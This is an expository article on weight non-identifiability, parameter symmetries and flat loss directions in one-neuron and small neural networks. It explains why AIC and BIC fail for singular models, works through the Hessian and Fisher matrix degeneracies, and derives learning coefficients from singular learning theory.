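# Symmetry, flat directions and non-identifiable weights in one-neuron and other small neural networks

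## The one-neuron network and what it means for weights to be non-identifiable

An artificial neural network uses a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs, and training searches for weights that fit a set of examples. Different weights can give exactly the same function. When they do, no amount of data is enough to distinguish them, and statisticians call the weights non-identifiable. This is sometimes only a minor nuisance, but most of the standard theory of fitted parameters assumes a single best setting, with the fit getting worse in every direction away from it, and that assumption often fails in neural networks.

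The smallest network with this problem has one hidden neuron and two weights:

f(x) = a tanh(bx)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve through the origin that levels off at −1 and 1. The input weight b sets how steeply the S rises, and the output weight a sets how high it goes. With several inputs, b becomes a vector w and bx becomes the weighted sum w·x. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) start their survey, *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, with this network, which they call trivial (their v and w are a and b here). The network is small enough to work out by hand, but the textbook theory already fails for it.

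### The model and its loss

To do statistics with the network, add noise to its output:

y = a tanh(bx) + ε

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log-probability of an observed y is then ½(y − a tanh(bx))² plus a constant, so least squares and maximum likelihood pick the same weights. Write Lₙ(a, b) for the average of this half squared error over n examples, and L(a, b) for its expected value on fresh data.

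Even perfect weights leave the noise unpredicted, so L never reaches zero. The useful quantity is the excess loss K(a, b), which is L(a, b) minus the lowest value L can take. If the true function f₀ is one that the neuron can compute, then

K(a, b) = ½ E[(a tanh(bx) − f₀(x))²]

with E the average over inputs. The weights at which K is zero make up the zero-loss set. This is the convention of Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, measure K from the true distribution instead of from the best available fit. The two versions agree when the network can compute f₀; when it can't, theirs stays above zero everywhere.

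A Bayesian analysis adds a prior φ(a, b), a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing data, such as two independent normal distributions. The posterior, the distribution after seeing data, is proportional to φ(a, b) exp(−nLₙ(a, b)). The integral of this expression over all weights is the marginal likelihood, up to a constant factor from the noise. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, a score for the whole model in which lower is better.

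The data affect the posterior only through Lₙ, and Lₙ depends on the weights only through the function they compute. So if two settings of the weights compute the same function, their posterior odds relative to each other equal their prior odds, however many examples there are.

### Two settings, one function

A model is identifiable if the map from parameters to probability distributions is one-to-one. Here are the outputs of the one-neuron network at three inputs for a few parameter settings.

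| (a, b) | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.490 | 0.924 | 1.523 |
| (−2, −0.5) | 0.490 | 0.924 | 1.523 |
| (1, 1) | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows agree because tanh is odd, so flipping the sign of both weights leaves the output unchanged. The third row has the same product ab, and therefore the same slope at the origin, but it levels off at a different height, so doubling one weight while halving the other is not a symmetry of a tanh neuron.

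If the function is nonzero, flipping the signs of both weights is the only change that preserves it. The height at which the curve levels off gives the size of a, and the slope at the origin gives ab, so the only possible settings are (a, b) and (−a, −b). These are isolated points. For example, no other setting near (2, 0.5) computes the same function.

The bottom two rows behave differently. If a = 0, the neuron's output is multiplied by zero, so b can be anything, and if b = 0, the neuron outputs zero, so a can be anything. Every point with ab = 0 therefore computes the zero function. These points form a cross made of the two axes of the weight plane, and moving along either axis changes no predictions. Amari and colleagues describe gluing together all weights that compute the same function. The cross then shrinks to one point, and the plane becomes two pieces, the increasing functions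 and the decreasing ones, that touch only at that point.

Adding constant terms (biases) doesn't fix this. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, consider one neuron of the form γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The output is ½ for every x if α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1. It is also ½ for every x if γ = ½ and δ = 0, whatever the values of α and β.

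### The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix

This problem can be detected locally with two matrices. The Hessian of K is the matrix of its second derivatives, and at a minimum it describes how steeply the loss curves upward in each direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive, the minimum is at the bottom of a bowl. If one is zero, the loss doesn't rise to second order in some direction, and the minimum is a degenerate point.

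The Fisher information matrix starts from the predictions: it measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters them. With unit Gaussian noise it is the average, over inputs, of the products of the derivatives of f. Those derivatives are tanh(bx) with respect to a, and a·x·sech²(bx) with respect to b, where sech² is the derivative of tanh. The entries are therefore

- for a with a: E[tanh²(bx)]
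- for a with b: a · E[x tanh(bx) sech²(bx)]
- for b with b: a² · E[x² sech⁴(bx)]

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, equally often, and the weights (a, b) are (2, 0.5). The matrix entries are then 0.397, 1.003 and 2.648, and the determinant is about 0.044, so the matrix has an inverse. At (0, 3), the entries are 0.995, 0 and 0, so the matrix has no inverse. The entries involving b are zero because changing b changes no prediction while a is zero. In general, the matrix is invertible exactly when a and b are both nonzero, provided the inputs take at least two different nonzero sizes.

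*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes that the two matrices are equal at a minimum if the network can compute the true function. If it can't, the Hessian has a second term, the average product of the leftover error and the second derivatives of f, so the two matrices can differ.

### What the classical theory gives, and the step that fails

When the Fisher matrix I is invertible at the true weights, a good deal follows. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, no unbiased estimator based on n examples can have a covariance smaller than I⁻¹/n. The maximum-likelihood estimate reaches that bound for large n, and its errors follow a normal distribution. At (2, 0.5) with the inputs above, inverting the matrix gives variances of about 60/n for the estimate of a and 8.9/n for b, so 10,000 examples pin a down to within roughly 0.08 and b to within 0.03. (This is after agreeing to keep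 b positive, since otherwise the estimate may land near the mirror copy.)

The two best-known rules for choosing among models rest on the same result. A model with d parameters trained on n examples fits its training data too well, by about d/(2n) in the average loss, and does worse on new data by about the same amount. Akaike's criterion (AIC) corrects for both by adding d to the summed loss nLₙ. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) approximates the free energy by adding (d/2) log n instead. Both penalties are proportional to the number of parameters. For two parameters and a thousand examples, they are 2 and 6.9.

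Both derivations approximate the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function. The derivation of BIC then integrates exp(−½n δᵀHδ) over small displacements δ of the weights, where H is the Hessian, which gives (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of H. Each of the d parameters contributes a factor n^(−½), and minus the logarithm of their product is the (d/2) log n term in BIC. If the determinant is zero, the formula divides by zero, and for this reason Murfet and colleagues call the use of BIC on neural networks a serious mathematical error.

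When the true function is zero, the excess loss is ½a²E[tanh²(bx)], which near the origin is approximately ½E[x²]·a²b². This has no quadratic term. Away from the origin on either axis, the loss curves across the axis but is flat along it. The loss is therefore not bowl-shaped around any of these minima, and more data does not change this.

The estimator also goes wrong when the data are pure noise. For any fixed b, finding the best a is ordinary regression on the single variable tanh(bx), and it lowers nLₙ by about ½Z(b)², where Z(b) is roughly a standard normal variable. Maximum likelihood then picks the b with the largest Z(b)². As n grows, the fitted a shrinks towards zero but the fitted b does not converge, and the gain in fit is about the maximum of ½Z(b)² over all b. Amari and colleagues set out the general form of this argument. They also report Kenji Fukumizu's 2003 result that, under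 certain conditions, the expected gain in multilayer networks grows like log n, whereas AIC allows for a gain that stays constant.

### Where the problem came from

Mathematicians were the first to study when a network's function determines its weights. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights, up to sign flips and reordering of the neurons, as long as no neuron is superfluous. Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, solved the uniqueness problem for one-hidden-layer networks with almost any analytic activation function. Charles Fefferman then extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks, under conditions that Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) list in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*: all weights must be nonzero, all biases must be nonzero and differ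 in magnitude within a layer, and certain ratios of weights must not equal simple fractions. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* remarks that these conditions evidently hold for generic networks. They exclude only a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random will satisfy them.

The truth isn't drawn at random, however. If someone fits a network with more neurons than the task needs, the best weights lie exactly in the set that the theorems exclude. Hagiwara, Toda and Usui ran into this problem in 1993, when they used AIC to choose the size of a network and got poor results. According to Amari and colleagues, they were the first to notice the problem and trace it to the singular structure of the model. The *Network Information Criterion* of Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994) extended AIC to general losses and to networks that cannot match the truth, but Hagiwara, Hayasaka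 and colleagues (2001) recalled in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression* that its derivation fails when the true function lies within the assumed family of networks.

Later researchers worked on separate parts of the problem. Fukumizu showed in 1996 that the Fisher matrix is invertible if the network is irreducible, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. For one neuron, this means that a and b are both nonzero. Shun-ichi Amari's group studied how training slows near the degenerate weights. Around 2001, Sumio Watanabe applied algebraic geometry to Bayesian inference. His approach replaces the parameter count with a smaller number, the learning coefficient, which can be computed even when the minimum is not bowl-shaped. In *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, Watanabe and Amari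 then studied the case where the true distribution lies near the degenerate set but not on it.

### Regular and singular models, and three targets

Murfet and colleagues call a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix is positive definite, which for a Fisher matrix is the same as invertible. Otherwise it is singular. The one-neuron network is singular by this definition. In Watanabe's definition, which also involves the target, a true distribution is regular for a model if the loss has a unique minimum and its Hessian there is positive definite. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the terms to individual points, so the same network is regular at (2, 0.5) and singular at (0, 3). Switching between these usages causes much confusion. A model that is singular in the first sense can still have a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, depending on the true distribution.

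Three targets cover the cases.

The one-neuron target is f₀(x) = 2 tanh(x/2). The loss is zero at two points, (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), and K curves upward in every direction around each. Read strictly, Watanabe's definition still classes this case as singular because the minimum isn't unique. Requiring b to be positive removes the second point, and the classical theory then applies.

For the **zero target**, f₀(x) = 0, the zero-loss set is the cross ab = 0, and every point on it is degenerate. Restricting the weights to positive values does not remove this degeneracy, because half of each axis remains at the edge of the allowed region.

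The **hump target** is f₀(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x/2). For positive x, it rises to about 0.55 near x = 0.75 and falls below 0.1 by x = 3. A single tanh neuron can't match this shape because its output only rises or only falls as x increases. With inputs spread continuously around zero, the neuron's best fit is nonzero but still leaves some error, so the Hessian there includes the term that depends on that error.

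Even when the network cannot represent the target, the best fit can be the zero function. If f₀(x) = x² and the inputs are symmetric about zero, every function a tanh(bx) is uncorrelated with the target, so the best fit is zero and the zero-loss set is again the cross. Biases prevent this. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that a network with biases and a tanh-like activation always beats the best constant prediction if there is anything to learn and the inputs have a density. They also prove that for every smooth model satisfying their identifiability conditions, there is some learnable relationship on which the best fit is a constant. On their reading, the lack of identifiability, which statisticians have mostly treated as a defect, is part of what sets neural networks apart from ordinary parametric models.

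## Symmetries of one hidden neuron and when they make the loss flat

The one-neuron target and the zero target both have more than one solution, but only the zero target gives the loss of the tanh neuron a flat direction, meaning a direction along which the excess loss K stays exactly zero. Most symmetries of a single neuron, which can be checked one at a time, do not create flat directions, although people often attribute flat loss surfaces to symmetry in general.

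A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. A neuron's symmetries depend on its activation function, the curve it applies to its weighted input. So far that curve has been tanh.

### The transformations and their proofs

The sign flip takes (a, b) to (−a, −b). It works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z):

(−a) tanh(−bx) = (−a)(−tanh(bx)) = a tanh(bx)

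The same two steps work for any odd activation. If the neuron has a bias s and computes a tanh(bx + s), the flip must change the sign of s too.

An even activation has the same value at z and −z. The bell curve exp(−z²) is an example. Here b changes sign by itself and a stays as it is:

a exp(−(−bx)²) = a exp(−(bx)²)

The logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or sigmoid, is neither odd nor even, but it satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Take the network γ + δσ(α + βx) from the previous section, and send (α, β, γ, δ) to (−α, −β, γ + δ, −δ):

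(γ + δ) − δσ(−α − βx) = (γ + δ) − δ(1 − σ(α + βx)) = γ + δσ(α + βx)

So the sigmoid also has a sign flip, if an output bias γ can absorb the leftover δ. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, put tanh and the sigmoid in one class of functions, those that equal a constant (0 for tanh, ½ for the sigmoid) plus an odd function. Flipping the sign of every weight of such a neuron lowers its output by twice that constant times the output weight.

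The ReLU activation, max(0, z), passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive c,

(a/c) max(0, cbx) = (a/c) · c · max(0, bx) = a max(0, bx)

so dividing a by c and multiplying b by c changes nothing. A linear neuron, which computes abx, allows negative c as well, and its sign flip is just the rescaling with c = −1. ReLU has no sign flip of its own, because max(0, −z) equals max(0, z) − z. Turning the neuron around therefore changes its output by −abx, and only a network with a separate linear term can make up the difference.

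These rules have a common form. In *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, Zhao, Ganev and colleagues (2022) look for transformations g that satisfy σ(gz) = π(g)σ(z) for every z. For one neuron, g and π(g) are ordinary numbers, and (a/π(g), gb) computes the same function as (a, b). Few activations have continuous symmetries of this kind. If the rule holds for every positive g, then setting z = 1 gives σ(g) = π(g)σ(1), and applying two scalings in a row gives π(gh) = π(g)π(h). The only continuous functions with this property are powers, so the activation must be a power of z, or zero, on each side of the origin. ReLU and linear activations have this form, but tanh does not because it levels off.

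| Activation | Transformation | Solutions for a non-constant target |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (tanh) | (a, b) → (−a, −b) | two points |
| Even (bell curve) | (a, b) → (a, −b) | two points |
| Sigmoid with output bias | (α, β, γ, δ) → (−α, −β, γ + δ, −δ) | two points |
| ReLU | (a, b) → (a/c, cb), c > 0 | one branch of a hyperbola |
| Linear | (a, b) → (a/c, cb), c ≠ 0 | both branches |

The last column assumes a target that the neuron can compute and inputs spread over an interval around zero.

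Other components add more symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying b by a positive number then has no effect, so with a single input x, only the sign of b still matters. Swapping two hidden neurons is a symmetry of nearly every network, but it doesn't apply when there is only one hidden neuron.

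### Exact, local and data-dependent symmetries

Every symmetry in the table is exact, meaning that it preserves the function for all weights and all inputs. The equivalence of (0, 3) and (0, 4) is a local symmetry, which holds only at particular weights. Changing b from 3 to 4 preserves the function only because a is zero, and would change the predictions at a = 1.

The flatness of the cross ab = 0 does not come from the sign flip or from any other continuous map of the whole weight plane that preserves the tanh neuron's function. Where a and b are both nonzero, only (a, b) and (−a, −b) compute the same function, so such a map must either fix each point or negate it. By continuity, it does the same thing throughout a quadrant and on the half-axes that border it, so it cannot slide a point along an axis.

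In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call a set of symmetries complete if it connects every pair of weight settings that compute the same function. By this standard, the sign flip is complete for every function a tanh neuron can compute except the zero function. Rescaling is also incomplete for the zero function. The neuron max(0, bx + s) outputs zero everywhere at both (b, s) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no positive factor turns one setting into the other.

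A data-dependent symmetry preserves the outputs only on certain inputs. Suppose the only training input is x = 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (0.790, 2) both give the output 0.762, as does every point on the curve a = 0.762/tanh(b), so the training loss is constant along that curve. At x = 2, however, the two settings give 0.964 and 0.789. Adding a training input with a different nonzero absolute value removes the freedom to change the weights without changing the training outputs, because the Fisher information matrix is then invertible wherever a and b are both nonzero.

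A transformation can also preserve the loss while changing the function. For example, flipping the sign of a alone negates every prediction, but if the target is x² and the inputs are symmetric about zero, the expected squared error stays the same because the predictions are uncorrelated with the target either way. Zhao and colleagues would class this as a distribution symmetry. It disappears when the inputs are not symmetric about zero.

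### What the sign flip does to the loss

Zhao, Ganev and colleagues prove that an exact symmetry maps minima to minima. For the sign flip, this follows from K(−a, −b) = K(a, b). Differentiating both sides twice shows that the Hessians at (a, b) and (−a, −b) are equal, so the flip cannot make a minimum flatter.

For the one-neuron target 2 tanh(x/2), with inputs 1 and 2 equally likely, the Hessian of K has eigenvalues of about 3.03 and 0.015 at both (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). Both eigenvalues are positive, so these are two ordinary minima, and more data will eventually determine the weights up to flipping both signs. However, K curves very little in one direction, because raising a and lowering b in the right proportion changes the predictions only slightly. This matters at small sample sizes, and a later section covers such near-symmetries.

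There is also no path between the two copies that stays at the minimum loss. Any continuous path from (2, 0.5) to (−2, −0.5) must cross an axis, where the neuron outputs zero. The excess loss there is half the mean square of the target, which is 0.794 in this example. The excess loss on the straight path through the origin never rises above that, so the barrier is exactly 0.794 high.

### The saddle at the origin

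The flip leaves one point in place, the origin. Since the loss is the same at (a, b) and (−a, −b), its slope at the origin must be zero in every direction, whatever the target. So the origin is always a critical point. Its type follows from an expansion for small weights, where a tanh(bx) is approximately abx:

L(a, b) ≈ ½E[y²] − ab · E[xy]

At the origin, the second derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero and the mixed derivative is −E[xy], so the Hessian has eigenvalues E[xy] and −E[xy]. If E[xy] is nonzero, the loss falls along one diagonal and rises along the other, so the origin is a saddle.

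In the running example, E[xy] is 1.985. The loss falls along a = b, towards both minima, and rises along a = −b, where the neuron's curve slopes the wrong way. It does not change along the axes, because the output there is zero. With several inputs, E[xy] becomes a vector, and the Hessian at the origin has only two nonzero eigenvalues, plus and minus the length of that vector.

If E[xy] is zero, the Hessian at the origin is also zero. This happens for the target x² with symmetric inputs, and for the zero target.

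### The hyperbola of a ReLU or linear neuron

A continuous symmetry does flatten the loss. Suppose the target is f₀(x) = x, the inputs are still 1 and 2, and the neuron is a ReLU. For positive b the neuron computes abx, so

K(a, b) = ½E[x²](ab − 1)²

with E[x²] = 2.5. The loss is zero all along the curve ab = 1, and the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) are equally good. The Hessian at a point of this curve has rows 2.5(b², ab) and 2.5(ab, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0, along the curve, and 2.5(a² + b²), across it.

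This happens for every target with a nonzero solution, because rescaling changes a and b whenever both are nonzero. With several inputs and a weight vector w, rescaling still gives one flat direction, however many weights w contains.

Differentiating L(a/c, cb) with respect to c at c = 1 gives a related identity, b · ∂L/∂b = a · ∂L/∂a. It holds wherever the loss is differentiable, not only at minima. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component along the symmetry direction.

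The curvature across the valley is 5 at (1, 1) and about 250 at (10, 0.1), although the two settings make identical predictions on every input. So the sharpness of a ReLU minimum, measured by its largest curvature, partly depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the flat direction because a² + b² changes along the curve.

### The cross and its Hessians

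Now return to tanh and the zero target, where K(a, b) = ½a²E[tanh²(bx)] and the zero-loss set is the cross ab = 0. The second derivatives of K are

- for a with a: E[tanh²(bx)]
- for a with b: 2a · E[x tanh(bx) sech²(bx)]
- for b with b: ½a² times the second derivative of E[tanh²(bx)]

At a point (0, b) with b nonzero, only the first of these is nonzero. The Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, E[tanh²(bx)], in the direction of a, and one zero eigenvalue in the direction of b. Near a point (a, 0) with a nonzero, tanh²(bx) is close to b²x², so the only nonzero entry at that point is a²E[x²], in the direction of b. The Hessian has rank 1 on every arm of the cross and rank 0 at the crossing, where all its entries are zero.

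With inputs 1 and 2, the curvature across the cross is as follows.

| Point (a, b) | Curvature across the arm | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.995 | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.024 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.025 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 62.5 | 1 |

The curvature differs between the two arms through the origin. It can't exceed 1 when a is zero, however large b gets, because tanh never exceeds 1, but when b is zero it grows with a² without limit.

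Both valleys widen towards the crossing. Near it, K is approximately ½E[x²]a²b², which rises with the fourth power of the distance from the crossing along a diagonal. Moving both weights from 0 to 0.1 raises the excess loss by about 0.00012. Changing a from 0 to 0.1 at b = 3 raises it by 0.0050, forty times as much. The next section measures this extra room around the crossing.

The neuron's output is zero on the cross, so the training loss is constant there too, for any data. But in a finite training set the noise correlates with tanh(bx) by chance, which gives the training loss a slope across the arms. Most points on the cross are therefore not minima of the training loss, even though all of them minimise the expected loss.

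### Constant neurons and neurons that are always off

A bias changes which weights are degenerate. If w = 0, the neuron a tanh(wx + s) outputs the constant a tanh(s) for every input x.

Suppose the target is the constant 0.5. Then (a, w, s) = (1, 0, 0.549) and (2, 0, 0.255) are both solutions. The solutions form curves along which the output weight grows as the bias shrinks, and the Hessian has rank 2 out of 3, provided that the inputs vary. The loss is flat along these curves because, when w is zero, a and s affect only the constant output, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. This flat direction occurs even though the target is nonzero and the neuron is not switched off.

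For the zero target, the biased neuron's zero-loss set is larger than the cross. It contains the plane a = 0, where w and s are free, and the line w = s = 0, where a is free.

Adding an output bias gives the network γ + δσ(α + βx), which is degenerate at every constant function. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that if β = 0, the derivatives of the output with respect to γ and δ are both constant in x, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. For a constant target there are two surfaces of solutions, one with δ = 0 and one with β = 0. The Fisher matrix has rank 2 out of 4 on each surface, except on the line where they meet, where the rank is 1.

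The loss can be even flatter with a ReLU neuron. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the neuron computes a max(0, x − 3). Its output is zero unless x is above 3, so it is off on all the data, and it stays off if all three of its weights change a little. The loss is therefore constant under any small change to these weights. At the center of the tanh cross, the Hessian is also zero, but the fourth-order term makes the loss rise along the diagonals.

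If the target is zero, every point in this region is a perfect solution. If the target isn't zero, the region is a plateau where the loss is above its minimum but the gradient is zero. In both cases the flatness depends on the data, because adding an input at x = 10 would turn the neuron on. A tanh neuron with nonzero a and w never switches off like this, since its output is zero at only one value of x.

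### The cone in the space of functions

The pictures so far show weights. Amari and colleagues also draw the set of functions that the neuron can compute, where the whole cross is a single point. If the only inputs are 1 and 2, this set can be drawn in the plane, because only a function's two outputs, (f(1), f(2)), matter.

For a fixed b, the pair a·(tanh(b), tanh(2b)) traces a straight line through the zero function as a varies. The line's slope is tanh(2b)/tanh(b), which is close to 2 for small b and falls towards 1 as b grows. The neuron's functions therefore fill a double wedge between the lines of slope 1 and slope 2, with the increasing functions in one half and the decreasing functions in the other. The edges are not in the set, except for the tip, because they would need b to be infinite or zero. With three inputs, the lines form a curved surface in three-dimensional space, a double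 cone with its tip at the zero function.

Near an ordinary point, the wedge looks like a small piece of a plane, with two independent directions to move in. No smooth change of coordinates can make it look that way at the tip. Amari and colleagues credit Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1997) with showing that cones of this kind are generic in such models.

With a single input, the two pieces meet only at one point. With two or more inputs, they also connect away from that point, because the weight vector w can rotate into −w without passing through zero.

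The wedge also shows why the maximum-likelihood estimate usually doesn't exist when the data are pure noise. Suppose there are equally many examples at each of the two inputs. The best unrestricted fit is the pair of average outputs, and for pure noise this pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the tip. The double wedge covers about 37 of 360 degrees, so about nine times in ten the averages fall outside it. The nearest function then lies on an edge, which no finite weights can reach, and fitting pushes b towards infinity, or pushes b towards zero while a grows without bound.

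### What non-identifiability makes possible

The two theorems of Chatterjee and Sudijono from the previous section point to a benefit of these properties, which so far have looked like defects. In both theorems, there is something to learn about Y from X if knowing X reduces the variance of Y on average, that is, if E[Var(Y | X)] < Var(Y). Always predicting the mean of Y gives a squared error of Var(Y), so a model has learned something if its best fit has a lower error.

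The theorem that networks always beat this constant prediction holds for any number of hidden layers. It also covers ReLU, where the inputs don't need a density but the last hidden layer must have at least two neurons.

The proof has two parts. First, if the average of Y varies with X at all, then some straight cut through the input space has a different average of Y on its two sides. (If no such cut existed, a Fourier transform would show that the average of Y doesn't vary, which is a contradiction.) Second, a network can approximate a step function that jumps at that cut. A steep sigmoid is nearly a step, but a single ReLU keeps rising, so it takes two of them to build a step that levels off. The output weight and output bias set the two heights of the step to the two averages.

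The theorem about other models concerns any smooth family of functions with d parameters that has some setting θ₀ where the prediction is constant. It requires that

- the Fisher matrix at θ₀ is invertible,
- any function close to the one at θ₀ comes from parameters close to θ₀ (they call this strong identifiability),
- the second derivatives of the model near θ₀ stay under control, and
- the inputs take more than d + 1 different values.

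Then there is a non-constant relationship on which the model's best fit is the constant one.

Their example compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx), with the same curve given an output weight and an output bias, γ + δσ(α + βx). Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and let Y be 1 with probability ½ + εg(x) and 0 otherwise, where g is bounded, even and averages to zero. For small enough ε, the best logistic regression predicts ½ at every x.

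For example, let Y be 1 with probability 0.6 in the outer half of the distribution, where |x| is above 0.674, and with probability 0.4 in the inner half. A logistic curve does no better than the constant prediction ½. A steep curve predicts values near 0 and 1, which are much too extreme, and a shallow one is nearly a straight line, which can't fit an even pattern. The network can shrink a steep step at x = −0.674 to predict 0.6 to the left and 0.467 to the right. Its squared error is 0.2467, compared with 0.25 for the constant and 0.24 for the best possible predictor.

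So the guaranteed improvement may be small. In this example the step recovers a third of what there is to learn, and the theorem guarantees only an improvement greater than zero. The theorem also applies only to the best fit with unlimited data and doesn't establish whether training finds it.

A model can be non-identifiable and still learn nothing about its target. For example, the network a tanh(bx), without biases, is non-identifiable at the zero function, but with symmetric inputs it learns nothing about the target x². The second theorem shows that, under the smoothness and input conditions, a model that always learns something must be degenerate, or fail strong identifiability, wherever its prediction is constant. The sigmoid network with biases fits this description because its Fisher matrix has no inverse at any setting where the output is constant.

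### Searching for symmetries by computer

Algebra is enough to find the symmetries of one neuron. For larger architectures, nobody knows whether the published lists of symmetries are complete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automates the search.

Their method uses a derivative test. A continuous family of transformations preserves the output if and only if, at every weight setting, the output has zero derivative in the direction the transformations move the weights. For the rescaling (a, b) → (a/c, cb), that derivative is b · ∂f/∂b − a · ∂f/∂a. With a ReLU, this is zero wherever the derivative exists. With tanh, it is a(bx sech²(bx) − tanh(bx)), which at a = 2 and b = 0.5 is −0.14 for x = 1 and −0.68 for x = 2, so rescaling changes the output.

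The search trains a neural network to propose the motion. Its objective penalises any change in the output and any difference between the result of two successive moves and that of the single move that should equal them. It also penalises motion that is too small, because otherwise not moving at all would minimise the objective. On linear and ReLU networks, the method recovered the known symmetries.

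The symmetries that Zhao and colleagues found beyond the known list depend on the data. In a small sigmoid network with one fixed input, they learned a transformation that changes one neuron's input weight and offsets the effect by changing another neuron's output weight. The weights involved moved by a median of 12%, and the two changes in output nearly cancelled. On fresh inputs, the same weight changes altered the output much more.

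They also derive an explicit formula for such motions. Each motion changes one hidden neuron and adjusts the output weights of k others to keep the outputs on k inputs fixed, so k must be smaller than the number of hidden neurons.

The largest test used Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The learned motion changed the selected weights by a median of 0.069%. On the protected text, the model's outputs drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. When Zhao and colleagues kept the change to the first neuron and removed the compensation, the drift grew 49-fold.

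These results show that the search works at scale, but they do not add flat directions to the expected loss K, which averages over all inputs rather than one short text. The number of exact symmetries is still unknown for most architectures. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether that number depends on symmetry in the data or changes during training.

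## How flat directions lower effective complexity

Counting parameters overstates a model's complexity when some weights can change without changing the function the model computes. Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures the volume of weights whose error is within a small tolerance of the minimum, and how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance is reduced.

### The volume law

Choose a small tolerance ε (a plain number here, not the noise in the model), and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights whose excess loss K is below ε. With two weights, V is an area. For a very wide class of losses, as ε goes to zero,

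V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, leaving more weights that are nearly optimal. If m is 1, dividing a small tolerance by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as an amount of information. The smaller the share of a region that low-loss weights occupy, the more bits it takes to locate them, and halving a small loss tolerance adds about λ bits.

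For the bowl K = a² + b², the weights with K below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With d weights, the disc becomes a d-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Unequal curvatures stretch the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes c but not the exponent λ.

The one-neuron target, 2 tanh(x/2) with inputs 1 and 2, has two such ellipses, which are mirror copies of each other. Each has an area of about 29.8ε, which is large because the loss curves weakly in one direction. Together they cover about 59.6ε. Neither the weak curvature nor the mirror copy changes the exponent of ε, which is 1.

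### The area around a cross

For the zero target, K is roughly proportional to a²b² near the origin. Take K = a²b² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and write t = √ε. The condition K < ε then becomes |ab| < t. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, b can take any value up to 1 if a is below t, and any value up to t/a otherwise. The area in this quadrant is

t + ∫ₜ¹ (t/a) da = t + t log(1/t)

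and the four quadrants together give

V = 4t(1 + log 1/t)

| Tolerance ε | Cross, a²b² | Bowl, a² + b² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.224 | 0.000314 | about 710 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0316 | 0.00000314 | about 10,000 |

The area of the cross is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

The arms of the cross determine the exponent, and the crossing adds the logarithm. If the loss were b², the zero-loss set would be a single line, and the region where the loss is below the tolerance would be a strip of area 4√ε, with λ = ½ and m = 1. On the cross, the strip widens towards the center. In one quadrant, its area between a and 2a is t log 2, so each halving of the distance to the center adds the same area until a reaches t.

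For the tanh neuron, each arm of the cross has λ = ½ on its own, so the crossing does not lower λ. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a blog post that introduces the theory, instead attributes the theory's effects to the singularities of the minimum-loss set, which for this neuron means the crossing. The crossing does increase the area within tolerance at practical values of ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, that area is 0.224 for the cross, compared with a combined 0.08 for two separate lines.

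The values λ = ½ and m = 2 for a²b² also hold for the tanh loss. With inputs 1 and 2, K = ½a²E[tanh²(bx)] lies between 0.377a²b² and 1.25a²b² everywhere on the square. The volume of the region where K is below a given threshold therefore lies between two volumes that follow the law with these values. Such bounds are useful throughout the subject because they allow a complicated loss to be replaced with a simple polynomial of comparable size.

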